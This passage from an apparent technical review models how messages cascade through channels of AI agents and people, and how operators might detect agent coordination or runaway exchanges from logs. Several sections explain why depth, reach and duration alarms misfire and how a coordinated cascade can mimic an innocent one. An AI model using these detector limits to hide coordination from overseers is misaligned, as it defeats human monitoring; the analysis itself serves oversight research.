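Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 agents adopts only once 20 others have. When 20 have adopted, the other 980 do so the next time they read the channel. They all respond directly to the posts of the first 20, so the cascade has a depth of 1. The log contains a quiet period followed by a mass of nearly simultaneous posts, which looks much like the result of an order. But the cascade could also start with 20 agents responding to the same faulty monitoring page, and the other 980 would then adopt without having seen it.

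The same switch occurs when the threshold is a fraction. *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* (2016) analyses networks where all agents have the same number of contacts and the same threshold. The outcome depends on whether the initial share of adopters exceeds a critical value, which is close to the threshold fraction when agents have many contacts. With a threshold of 2%, a channel of 1,000 needs about 20 starters and a channel of 2,000 needs about 40. Adding members therefore makes such a cascade harder to start, as adding contacts does on a sparse network.

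Thresholds that differ between agents can produce a long chain. With exactly one agent at every threshold from 0 to 999, as in Granovetter's crowd, the last would adopt at step 999. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, asks what happens if one instigator starts the cascade and the other agents' thresholds are drawn at random, with every value equally likely. The chain usually hits a gap and stalls. The expected share of agents that adopt is about

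√(π / 2N),

which is 13% of a group of 100 and 4% of a group of 1,000. Fontanari's exact formula also gives the extremes. The instigator remains alone with probability 0.37, and everyone joins with probability 1/N.

For cascades that are small compared with the channel, that formula reduces to the one Luo and colleagues give for a branching process with R = 1. Agents with evenly spread random thresholds therefore produce the same mix of small cascades as agents that flip a coin at every exposure, if the coin's odds make R exactly 1. An observer could collect thousands of these small cascade sizes without learning which rule the agents follow.

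Small changes in the thresholds can move a large channel between almost no adoption and full adoption. Fontanari models this by setting the share of agents with a threshold of x or less to x^α, where α = 1 means the thresholds are evenly spread. In a channel of 1,000, a single adopter brings in about four others directly when α is 0.8, but only one in four such adopters brings in anybody when α is 1.2. In an infinitely large group, a single instigator brings in everyone when α is below 1 and a negligible share when it is above 1. In a finite group of N agents, the change is gradual, over a range of α that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In groups with a permanent cluster of agents whose thresholds are very high, Fontanari finds that one instigator never brings in everyone, and the reach grows smoothly as the other agents' thresholds fall.

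### When agents read only the latest posts

All these calculations assume that a post remains visible until everyone has read it. Many agents see only a window of recent posts each time they run. Suppose the window holds L posts, each agent reads once every interval T, at its own random moment, and the channel receives λ posts per unit of time. A post stays in view for a time L/λ. If that is shorter than T, only a fraction L/(λT) of the agents ever see it, and the reproduction number becomes

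R = p(N − 1) × L/(λT).

If 1,000 agents each read the latest 50 posts every 30 minutes and ten new posts arrive each minute, a post stays in view for five minutes and one agent in six sees it. This reduces an R of 50 to 8.3 and an R of 2 to 0.33, which is too low for a large cascade. Unrelated posts can therefore stop a message from spreading, so an observer might see more cascades on a quiet day than on a busy one.

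R does not always depend on the number of members. If every agent posts once each time it reads, the channel receives N posts per interval, each post reaches about L readers, and R is approximately pL. With p = 0.05 and a window of L = 20 posts, R is about 1 whether the channel has 100 members or 10,000. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) studies a similar model of human feeds, in which feed length is one of three parameters. When users rarely forward messages, cascade sizes resemble those of a branching process with R below 1. As the forwarding probability rises, cascades that cross the whole network become more common.

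A fast cascade also pushes its own posts out of view. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, agents in the second step faced 50 new adopters. If all agents read at the same moment and see only the latest 20 posts, the chance of adoption in that step falls from 92% to 64%. That leaves about 340 agents for the third step instead of 73, and they also see only 20 posts, so the cascade takes more steps to finish. A threshold agent that needs 20 adopters but sees only 15 posts at a time will never adopt unless it remembers what it read earlier.

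Evidence from people suggests how strong such limits can be. Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, measured how often Twitter users reshared a web link that exactly one of the accounts they followed had posted. For a user who followed n accounts, the probability was close to

0.22 n^0.21 / (n + 0.53),

which falls almost in proportion to 1/n. They attribute this to attention, since new posts push older ones down the page and people look at only part of it. If agents in a channel responded in the same way to their n contacts, R would be 0.34 with 10 contacts, 0.58 with 100 and 0.94 with 1,000. A hundredfold increase in contacts would not even triple it. An agent whose software puts the whole channel into its prompt has no page to scroll down, so this pattern may not carry over. Operators would have to measure p at several channel sizes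 before relying on either extreme.

### How long a cascade can last

If every agent reads the channel at least once in each interval T, and posts as soon as it adopts, then each adoption follows its parent by at most T. A cascade therefore satisfies

duration ≤ depth × T.

The 1,000-agent cascade with p = 0.05 ends within three intervals, whatever their length, so a longer duration may mean only that the operator chose a slower timer. Time spent composing a post or waiting for a busy server would have to be added to T.

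The timer can also shape the pattern within a cascade. Suppose the other seven server agents each read the channel once every eight minutes, each at its own random moment, and confirm the first claim as soon as they see it. On average, the earliest of their posts comes one minute after the first claim, the next comes after two minutes, and so on up to seven. This matches the log from 9:00 to 9:07, in which the agents posted once a minute, but a chain in which each agent answers the previous one after a minute would match it too.

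The bound is useful only if T matches what the agents actually do. Early commentators said that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, checked in about every four hours. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found hardly any sign of a shared four-hour rhythm in the site's first week. Among comments that received a reply, the median delay was 4.55 seconds, whereas a bound based on the advertised interval would have allowed four hours for each step. Eziz had no record of when individual agents checked in, and notes that unsynchronised timers could hide the rhythm. An operator with those records can measure T directly, then check whether a cascade moved faster or slower than the agents' schedule explains.

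### Eight posts without reply links

If the server room does not record reply links, the depth of its eight posts depends on how the observer assigns them. It is 1 if the observer treats every later post as a reply to the first, and 7 if the observer treats each as a reply to the post just before it. The second post has one possible parent, the third has two, and so on up to seven for the eighth, so the same log fits 5,040 possible trees. One of these has a depth of 1, one has a depth of 7, and about half have a depth of 3. For the cascade of 1,000 agents whose true depth is 3, treating each post as a reply to the one before it would give a depth of 999.

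Better records can't fully solve the problem, because an adoption may not have a unique parent even in the model. In the 1,000-agent example, agents that adopt in the second step have each faced about 50 new adopters. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, two or more attempts would have succeeded for 78% of these agents. For those agents, as in a threshold model, no single post caused the adoption.

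Depth can be well defined even when the parent is ambiguous. All 50 possible parents in that example are one step from the first message, so the second-step adopter has a depth of 2 whichever of them the observer chooses. To determine depth this way, the observer needs to know when each agent read the channel. If all seven server agents last read it at 9:00:30, before anyone had repeated the claim, only the first post could have influenced them, so the depth cannot exceed 1, however late they posted. A log of reading times is therefore more useful for establishing depth than a comparison of the posts' wording.

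### Exchanges that feed themselves

In both models each agent adopts only once, so a cascade in a channel of N agents has at most N messages and a depth of at most N − 1. A runaway exchange breaks both limits because the same agents post repeatedly. Describing it requires a model that counts messages instead of adopters.

Statisticians use self-exciting processes, also called Hawkes processes, for events that make further events more likely for a while, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. Let each message draw a reply from each other agent with probability a. One message then draws

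n = a(N − 1)

replies on average, and each reply can draw replies of its own. The number n plays the part of R, but an agent that has already posted remains available, so the supply of possible repliers never runs out. If n is below 1, a first message leads to 1/(1 − n) messages on average, including itself. With a = 0.3, the results are:

| Agents | Replies per message | Average number of messages |
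|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | No finite average |

With four agents, every exchange eventually ends. With five, about 60% of exchanges still end by chance, usually within a few messages, but the other 40% continue until something outside the model stops them, such as a turn limit, an exhausted budget or a person. Even with four agents, the length of exchanges varies widely, with a mean of 10 messages and a standard deviation of 25, so an exchange of 50 messages is weak evidence that the channel has become unstable.

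If two agents must each acknowledge every message from the other, a and n are both 1, and the exchange never ends because no reply is left to chance. If they skip an acknowledgement one time in 50, the exchange lasts 50 messages on average.

The full model also says when messages arrive. The expected rate of messages at time t is

μ + n Σ g(t − tₖ),

where μ is the rate at which agents start new topics, the sum runs over all earlier messages, tₖ is the time of message k, and g describes how the replies to one message are spread over time. When n is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n). If a timer starts six topics an hour among the four agents above, the channel carries 60 messages an hour. Removing one agent reduces this to 15. An operator could use such a test to distinguish an exchange that feeds itself from a busy schedule, since removing one of four agents that merely post on timers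 would cut the traffic by about a quarter.

Observed bursts alone are harder to interpret, because a rise in either μ or n increases the number of messages. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), which simulates email networks, finds that language model agents respond too readily and warns that prompting them all at synchronised intervals may inflate activity further. It uses a Hawkes process that combines daily and weekly rhythms with bursts to determine when each agent may act. Only an agent's own past activity raises its chance of acting, and the language model determines how it responds to others. This worked well enough for the simulation, but it would not suit a detector of runaway exchanges, which must measure the effect of one agent's messages on another.

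The assumption that a is constant is also doubtful. Agents may lose interest as an exchange becomes repetitive, which would lower a and end the exchange, or they may copy the pattern of earlier acknowledgements, which would raise a. As with adoption, only experiments can show which happens.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations can be compared for a channel of 1,000 agents that all read at the same time, once every interval T. One agent posts first. Under directed coordination, an operator has told the rest to endorse that post at their next reading. Under a common response, the rest consult the same faulty source at that reading. Unplanned coordination appears three times because the result depends on how the agents respond to one another. The log has no reply links, so the observer attributes each post to one made at the previous reading.

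These measured values are wrong for a common response, where the true depth and reach are 0 because no agent took the claim from another. The operator in the first row could also imitate any other row by staggering the instructions. If agents read at different moments, early posts can influence later ones within a single interval, so even the difference between one step and three may disappear. The number of messages per agent, which is not in the table, clearly distinguishes a runaway exchange, since each agent posts many messages in a runaway exchange and only one under the other explanations as described here.

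Cells that share a letter coincide, or can coincide if an observer looks while a runaway exchange is still in progress.

| Explanation | Depth | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed coordination | 1 (A) | 999 (B) | T (C) |
| Common response | 1 (A) | 999 (B) | T (C) |
| Unplanned coordination, every agent needs one adopter | 1 (A) | 999 (B) | T (C) |
| Unplanned coordination, independent cascade with R = 50 | 3 | 999 (B) | 3T |
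| Unplanned coordination, independent cascade with R = 2 that takes off | About 16 (D) | About 800 | About 16T (E) |
| Runaway exchange | Rises until something stops it (D) | Anything up to 999 (B) | Until something stops it (E) |

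## What records of human cascades reveal about content and intent

Different causes can produce cascades with the same depth, reach and duration. Records of human cascades help show how much these measures reveal in practice, because fact-checkers have judged many of the messages independently of how they spread. Falsehood and coordination are different properties, but attempts to infer falsehood from the shape of a cascade run into problems that would also affect a detector of coordinated agents.

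### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues used verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed in 95% to 98% of cases. They searched Twitter for English-language replies that linked to a fact-checking site, then collected the tweets those replies answered, along with all their retweets. The cascades date from 2006 to 2017 and involve about 3 million people. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, who reanalysed the data, count 82,605 false cascades and 19,287 true ones, with the rest mixed.

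False stories spread further than true ones on every measure. True stories never went deeper than 10 steps, while the deepest false ones passed 19. True stories rarely involved more than 1,000 people, but the top 1% of false cascades involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. False stories also had higher maximum breadth and structural virality, and the gap was widest for political news.

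The most striking of these figures describe very few cascades, since only about eight false ones (the top 0.01%) went deeper than 19. False cascades also outnumbered true ones four to one, so the deepest false cascade would probably have been deeper than the deepest true one even if both kinds spread in the same way. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) found in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* that 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 cascades had no retweets. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel reported that the average tweet was 1.78 steps from the original in false cascades and 1.28 in true ones.

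The fact-checkers' choice of stories does not seem to explain the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had investigated. The students worked separately and agreed on 90% of the cascades, and false stories again produced larger, deeper and broader cascades than true ones.

The users who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and tweeted less than those who spread true ones. After controlling for these traits of the original tweeter, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. False stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers suggest that people share false news because it is novel, but do not claim to have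 shown that novelty causes retweets.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Larger cascades are usually deeper, because a large cascade has to be broad, deep or both. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) tested whether false stories were deeper than their size would suggest. According to Orozco Camacho's presentation of the paper, they paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size and left out cascades that had no match. Almost all the structural differences between true and false cascades then disappeared. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

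A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. In the data of Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, the average tweet drew 0.977 retweets in false cascades and 0.879 in true ones. Every tweet in a cascade except the first is a retweet, so these averages imply mean sizes of about 43 and 8 tweets. The averages are not clean estimates of the reproduction number R, because they mix original tweets with retweets.

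Juul and Ugander applied the same test to the videos, images, news stories and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected. The collection included about 350,000 popular cascades, those with more than 100 retweets, according to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania. Petitions produced deeper and more viral cascades than the other types, even among cascades of the same size. Shape can therefore contain information that size does not, but true and false news cascades of the same size differed little in shape.

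### When shape depends only on size

Juul and Ugander also worked out when a difference in infectiousness can affect shape. They considered an infinitely large group in which everyone is in contact with everyone else, so that adopters never run out of new people to convert. In the independent cascade model, the number of adoptions that each message produces then follows a Poisson distribution. If message i produces kᵢ adoptions, the probability of a particular tree of s messages is the product of the probabilities for its messages:

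e^(−sR) R^(s − 1) / (k₁! k₂! … kₛ!).

The exponent of R is s − 1 because every message except the first is an adoption. R appears only in the part that is the same for all trees of size s, so it affects how likely a cascade is to reach that size but not which shape it takes. Once cascades are matched on size, any measure of shape, including depth, will have the same distribution in a more infectious group as in a less infectious one.

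The result also holds in the SIR model from epidemiology, in which each adopter keeps converting others until it stops at a random moment. A four-message SIR cascade consists of exactly three adoptions and four stops. R changes how likely those seven events are, but not the relative likelihood of the orders in which they can occur.

Cascades from the two models do not match each other, however. Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, stresses that the differences vanish only if the underlying model is the same. For four-message cascades, the calculation gives these probabilities at any value of R:

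| Shape | Depth | Independent cascade | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message responds to the one before | 3 | 37.5% | 20% |
| One message responds to the first, and two respond to that one | 2 | 18.75% | 20% |
| Two messages respond to the first, and one of them gets a response | 2 | 37.5% | 40% |
| All three respond to the first | 1 | 6.25% | 20% |

Star-shaped cascades are more common under the SIR (susceptible-infected-recovered) model because some adopters stay active for much longer than others and convert several people. If one group of agents posts a claim once and another keeps repeating it for varying periods, their cascades could differ in shape even if infectiousness and intent are the same.

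The assumption of an unlimited supply of contacts fails when a cascade fills a channel. In the 1,000-agent examples above, the cascade with an R of 50 reached all 999 other agents in 3 steps, while the one with an R of 5 reached about 990 in 7. They were almost the same size but differed in depth because one was more infectious. Matching cascades by size therefore removes the effect of infectiousness when they are small, but not when they reach most of the channel.

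A later study found that warning labels changed the shape of cascades in ways that size could not explain. Slaughter and colleagues examined 40,078 posts on X, formerly Twitter, for which users had proposed corrections called community notes. X attached a note to 6,757 of them, and the researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had a similar history but no note. Notes reduced the average number of reposts from 2,234 to 1,975 and the average maximum depth from 16.61 to 15.87. Among posts whose cascades grew by similar amounts, those with notes added less depth and structural virality, but their breadth did not differ. This pattern is consistent with notes having more effect on people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than on those who get it directly from the author.

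### How the choice of parents changes depth

All the Twitter cascade depths depend on inferred parents. Like Goel and colleagues, Vosoughi and colleagues inferred each retweet's parent from the follower network and the times of the tweets, which assumes that people retweet only what they see from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues point out that half or more of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user does not follow.

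To see how much such assumptions matter, they rebuilt the same cascades with a method that chooses each parent at random from the earlier posters. The probability of choosing a given poster is

γ × (follower share) + (1 − γ) × (recency share).

The follower share is the candidate's share of all candidate parents' followers. The recency share is proportional to t^(−α), where t is the time since the candidate posted, so a larger α favours the latest posts more strongly. DeVerna and colleagues tried nine combinations of γ and α and generated 100 versions of each cascade for each combination.

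They then compared the nine settings and the original method in pairs on depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. Of the 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference. Giving more weight to recency made the trees deeper and narrower. Individual links were even less stable than the overall measures. For cascades of more than about 100 messages, two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of the links that appeared in either.

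The server agents' eight posts, one a minute, show how this affects a depth threshold. Every agent in the channel has the same audience, so using follower share alone gives all earlier posts an equal chance of being the parent and puts the eighth post an average of 2.6 steps below the first. Using recency alone puts it an average of 3.7 steps below with α = 1.1 and 5.9 with α = 3. For the same log, an alarm for cascades at least five steps deep would usually stay silent with follower share and usually go off with recency at α = 3.

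A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the method used to build the trees, and a published figure such as 10 steps does not automatically apply to an agent channel. Comparing two groups of cascades is safer if the same method produced both, though a method can still favour one group if its messages arrive closer together. Researchers cannot check any reconstruction against the truth, because nobody has a full record of which exposure led to each retweet. Even a platform's own click data leave doubt when someone has clicked on several copies of a post.

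The choice of parent for each repost also affects which accounts seem influential. When DeVerna and colleagues ranked Twitter users by the retweets credited to them, rankings from the platform's data and from the reconstructed trees correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33. On Bluesky, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.61. An operator who used such a ranking to find the agent driving a cascade could easily pick the wrong one.

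### WhatsApp groups as shared channels

The closest human parallel to a shared agent channel is probably a group chat. *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups* (Caetano, Almeida and colleagues, 2019) examined WhatsApp groups, which at the time held up to 256 people. Every member receives every message in chronological order, and no algorithm chooses what to show. Members can also mark a message as a reply to an earlier one, so the researchers could follow recorded links instead of guessing which message each reply answered.

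Researchers joined 120 public Brazilian groups, 78 of them political, and collected 1,751,054 messages from 30,760 users between October 2017 and November 2018, a period that included a presidential election. To find false content, they compared the text in each reply tree with 862 false stories identified by Brazilian fact-checkers, then inspected the close matches by hand. They found 617 cascades with falsehoods in political groups and 49 in non-political ones. They labelled the other 149,528 cascades "unclassified", and these may include falsehoods that the search missed.

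Caetano and colleagues plot the distributions of depth, reach and duration for cascades in political and non-political groups. Overall, cascades lasted longer in political groups but were slightly deeper and involved more users in non-political ones. Cascades with falsehoods were deeper, involved more users and lasted longer in political groups than in non-political ones. Within each type of group, however, cascades with falsehoods ended sooner than unclassified ones. The researchers suggest that members lose interest once they recognise a story as false, but they did not test this.

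These comparisons do not control for size. The false political cascades involved more users, which may explain their greater depth, as on Twitter. The curves for falsehoods in non-political groups are also based on only 49 cascades.

A reply in a group chat is weaker evidence of spread than a retweet. Someone who answers "this is false" adds a message to the tree without adopting the claim, so a heated argument can look like a successful rumour. Reply links can also miss adoption, because people often respond without using the reply function. Text messages in reply trees made up 19% of everything posted, with about two per tree. Agents whose software always records a reply link would leave a more complete tree, but an observer would still have to read the messages to tell agreement from objection.

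Users in political groups also replied to their own messages. These self-replies made up twice the proportion of interaction patterns in political groups as in non-political ones, perhaps because people wanted to reinforce their own arguments. Self-replies increase a cascade's depth but not its reach.

### Why duration is a separate measure

On Twitter, false rumours lasted longer than true ones, the opposite of the pattern in the WhatsApp groups. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* gives the average cascade lifetime as 149.61 hours for false rumours and 71.62 hours for true ones. A rule that treated long cascades as suspicious would tend to flag false stories on Twitter but other content in the WhatsApp groups. The platforms, the topics or the distinction between retweets and replies could explain this difference, and neither comparison matched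 cascades on size.

Duration also depends heavily on a few late messages. In Pröllochs and Feuerriegel's data, tweets in false rumour cascades came a mean of 309 hours after the original, but a median of 12 hours. For true rumours, the mean was 156 hours and the median 1.5 hours. One person who shares an old tweet can add months to a cascade's duration but at most one step to its depth.

Elapsed time and depth have a near-zero correlation, as noted earlier, which is one sign that they measure different things. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel also found that they relate differently to falsehood. Their regression estimated how many retweets a tweet would draw, given its depth, its age relative to the original and the user's characteristics. When age rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of retweets fell by about 4% for true rumours and 8% for false ones. When depth rose by one standard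 deviation, it fell by 27% for true rumours but only 12% for false ones.

False rumours lost more of their appeal with time and less with distance from the source. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel interpret the smaller loss with distance as herding, in which users follow others instead of checking the story, although they acknowledge that depth does not measure herding directly. It may also be that only unusually appealing stories reach great depths. The regression allows for differences between cascades but does not match them on size.

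A story can also last longer than a cascade, because it can return in new cascades long after the first has ended. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, followed 123 stories through about 2 million tweets and counted between 1 and 31 peaks of activity per story. Ambiguous stories, whose truth was mixed or uncertain, tended to return more often. Ambiguity predicted the number of peaks better than falsehood did, though together they explained only a small part of the variation. Kauk and colleagues note that outside events often cause such peaks. Similarly, server agents might raise the same alarm every morning because a faulty report arrives then, and an observer who treated those alarms as one cascade would greatly overestimate its duration.

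### Detecting falsehood from shape alone

Differences between group averages do not necessarily let an observer classify individual cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues compared true and false cascades in their second sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This statistic helps estimate how well a simple threshold could work because, for a rule that flags every cascade above some depth, it equals the largest possible difference between the share of false cascades flagged and the share of true ones.

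| Measure | Largest possible difference between the shares flagged |
|---|---|
| Depth | 13.9 percentage points |
| Size | 13.1 percentage points |
| Maximum breadth | 13.9 percentage points |
| Structural virality | 6.6 percentage points |

A depth threshold that flagged 10% of true cascades would therefore flag at most 24% of false ones. Depth is also barely better than size at distinguishing the two, as expected if most of its information comes from size. A classifier that combined several measures could exceed these limits, but the matching results suggest that combining them would add little information on this kind of data.

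False alarms become a larger problem when the target is rare. Fewer than one in 200 of the WhatsApp cascades contained an identified falsehood. A rule that flagged 24% of those and 10% of the rest would flag about 160 cascades with identified falsehoods and about 15,000 others. Coordination among agents might be more or less common than this, so an operator would need an estimate of its frequency before acting on an alarm.

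Some researchers are more optimistic about structural detection. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2020) states its conclusion in its title. More recent work combines structure with other signals. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* (2026) presents TIDE-MARK, a system that follows how communities within a cascade change over time. The paper cites Juul and Ugander for the finding that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. They found such differences among videos, images, news and petitions, but almost none between true and false news. A convincing test of any structural detector would include cascades matched on size, since a classifier could otherwise succeed by learning that false stories had larger cascades in its training data.

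The topic and source of the stories would also need to vary between training and testing. Petition cascades differ in shape from news cascades even at the same size, so a detector trained on false petitions and true news might learn to recognise petitions instead of false content.

### What intent adds

Infectiousness, falsehood and intent are separate properties. Infectiousness is how readily people pass on a message, and it appears mainly in the size of the cascade. Falsehood is a property of the content, and on Twitter it was associated with greater infectiousness. Intent is what somebody was trying to do, and Vosoughi and colleagues say they make no claims about it. The false stories they studied may include deliberate lies, honest mistakes and jokes that readers took seriously.

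Readers who don't know the person making a false claim will respond to the same text in the same way whether that person invented it or made a mistake. The person's intent therefore won't change the distribution of cascade sizes and shapes. In an agent channel, a false alarm planted by an attacker could likewise spread exactly like one caused by a faulty sensor.

The presence of bots does not establish intent either. Vosoughi and colleagues removed suspected bots before their main analysis, then repeated it with the bots included. The bots accelerated true and false news by about the same amount, and false news still spread further. The results also held when the researchers excluded every cascade started by a bot. Bots therefore did not explain the difference in spread between true and false news.

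Intent is more likely to affect a cascade's shape when an operator controls the accounts that spread a message as well as the one that starts it. If the operator tells 50 accounts to repost the message directly, the cascade may be broader and shallower than others of its size. But a popular author with 50 attentive readers could produce the same shape, and so could agents following an approved emergency procedure. To test whether any measure separates these cases, researchers need to know which accounts received instructions, and fact-checkers' verdicts do not provide that information.

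## Experiments that measure when language model agents adopt a message

Researchers can choose what a language model agent sees before it decides whether to adopt a message, whereas they rarely know what each person in a human cascade saw before passing a message on. In the prompt, they give the agent a message, tell it how many other agents have adopted it, and ask for a decision. They repeat the prompt a few hundred times to estimate the probability of adoption, then change only the stated number of adopters to get the adoption curve, which shows how that probability varies with the number.

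Plotting an agent's probability of adopting a message against the number of its contacts that have already adopted it helps distinguish the two standard models. Under the independent cascade model, the curve rises most steeply at the first adopter. Under the threshold model, in which agents wait for several others to adopt, the curve is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Varying the total number of contacts as well shows whether the threshold is a number of adopters or a fraction of contacts.

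### Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured adoption curves for mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. Their prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed a post and stated that m of the k peers the user follows supported it. The model had to answer YES or NO on whether to reshare the post. The four posts said that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded and that everybody should have the right to own a gun. Baumann and Starnini used 147 values of k between 1 and 155 and repeated each query 200 times, which keeps the standard error at or below 3.5 percentage points.

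For every post, the probability of sharing was near 0 when only a small fraction of contacts had shared and near 1 when all had. The tipping fraction, at which the probability reaches one half, fell as the number of contacts rose:

| Contacts | Tipping fraction, across the four posts | Number of sharers this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 to 0.34 | 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 12 to 18 |

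An agent with 152 contacts needed more sharers among them than the 6 or 7 expected if the threshold were a fixed count, but fewer than the 43 to 52 expected if it were a fixed fraction of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, even though the fraction was 20% in both cases.

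The independent cascade model does not fit the same data. For the post about limiting migration, when one contact had shared it, the probability that an agent adopted it was 0.41 if the agent had two contacts and 0.20 if it had three. The model assumes a fixed chance of adoption per exposure, which would make the two figures equal. Contacts that had not shared the post evidently lowered the probability, as they do under a fractional threshold. The best fit is a threshold model in which each agent draws its threshold at random from a distribution that depends on how many contacts it has.

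The content of the post had the most effect on agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the probability of adoption was 0.82 for the gun post and between 0.02 and 0.23 for the others. The gun post therefore spread almost like a simple contagion among these agents, but agents using the same model with 20 contacts needed about six of them to share it first. Whether a contagion is simple or complex thus depends on the message and the number of contacts as well as the agent.

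If other models respond as mistral:7b does, a cascade will need more starters as a shared channel grows, though not in proportion to its membership. It could also start with fewer agents than the table suggests, because the curve has no sharp step. Suppose ten members of a 153-agent channel have adopted a claim, and each of the others has a 5% chance of following. About seven will follow, which brings the total to 17 and probably past the tipping point.

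### From one agent's curve to a whole cascade

Baumann and Starnini then simulated cascades in networks of 1,000 agents, with a call to the model for every decision. A randomly chosen group shared the post at the start. Every other agent decided each time another of its contacts shared, and an agent that refused could reconsider when the number rose again. The prompt contained no record of earlier refusals, so each decision was independent of the last. If f(m, k) is the measured probability of sharing at a single decision, an agent that has seen m contacts share has shared the post itself with probability

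F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Suppose an agent shares a message with probability 0.1 after seeing one sharer, 0.3 after two and 0.6 after three. If it decides anew after each sharer, the probability that it has shared the message after the third decision is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.75. If it reads the channel only once, after all three have shared, the probability is 0.6. Agents that check a channel often may therefore be more likely to adopt a message than agents that check it rarely, even if they read the same posts.

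The final size of a cascade follows from F without further calls to the model. Let ρ be the share of agents that start the cascade and q the probability that a contact ends up sharing. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w(k) A(k, q),

where w(k) is the probability that a random link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. Starting from q = 0, the calculation feeds each result back into the right-hand side until q stops changing. A similar average over all the agents then gives the share that adopt.

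Baumann and Starnini used two kinds of random network, with an average of two or five contacts, and a third kind with hubs. In the hub networks, most agents had three to five contacts but a few had more than 100. The theory predicts that a cascade will reach half the agents once this percentage share the post at the start:

| Post | Random, average of 2 contacts | Random, average of 5 contacts | With hubs |
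|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Stop migration | Not reached by 30 | 21.1 | 13.3 |
| Defund the police | 18.7 | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

In the full simulations, the tipping points were close to the predictions, ranging from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random networks and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the networks with hubs. The police post spread slightly earlier than predicted. The agreement is less impressive because the simulated agents received exactly the prompts that had produced the curve. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that such agreement should be expected if the measurement includes everything the agents respond to.

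A single averaged curve made much worse predictions. The simplest average gives equal weight to each number of contacts found in the network, however few agents have it. On the networks with hubs, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the weight. Because these agents had low tipping fractions, the averaged curve made everyone else look too easy to persuade and predicted that 1% of agents or fewer could start a global cascade. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average made agents look too hard to persuade. It gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 0.45 probability of sharing instead of 0.82, so it missed a cascade that occurred. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the typical error but did not remove it.

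Applying one response curve, taken from an agent with 155 contacts, to every agent also failed. Baumann and Starnini found that every network tipped at once when they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared the post, but that the post hardly spread when they matched by the number.

All agents in a shared channel have the same number of contacts, so averaging over different numbers of contacts causes no error there. An operator would still have to measure the curve at that channel's size, and again after adding many members. Remeasuring may be less necessary in other settings. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a model from the physics of magnets to agents that repeatedly revise their opinions. The fitted model predicted behavior on questions and kinds of network that were not used to fit it.

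### Credible claims and clustered networks

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) varied the claim, its source and the agent's personality. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted it. The researchers calculated the probability of adoption from the scores the model assigned to the answers ADOPT and DECLINE, rather than by repeating the prompt.

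The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsers grew. For a plausible forecast, it reached one half with 3 endorsers if they were experts, but with 9.4 if they were unreliable (interpolated between 9 and 10). Less plausible forecasts needed more endorsers. Agents with a credulous personality adopted after a single endorsement, while those with a hardened one never adopted.

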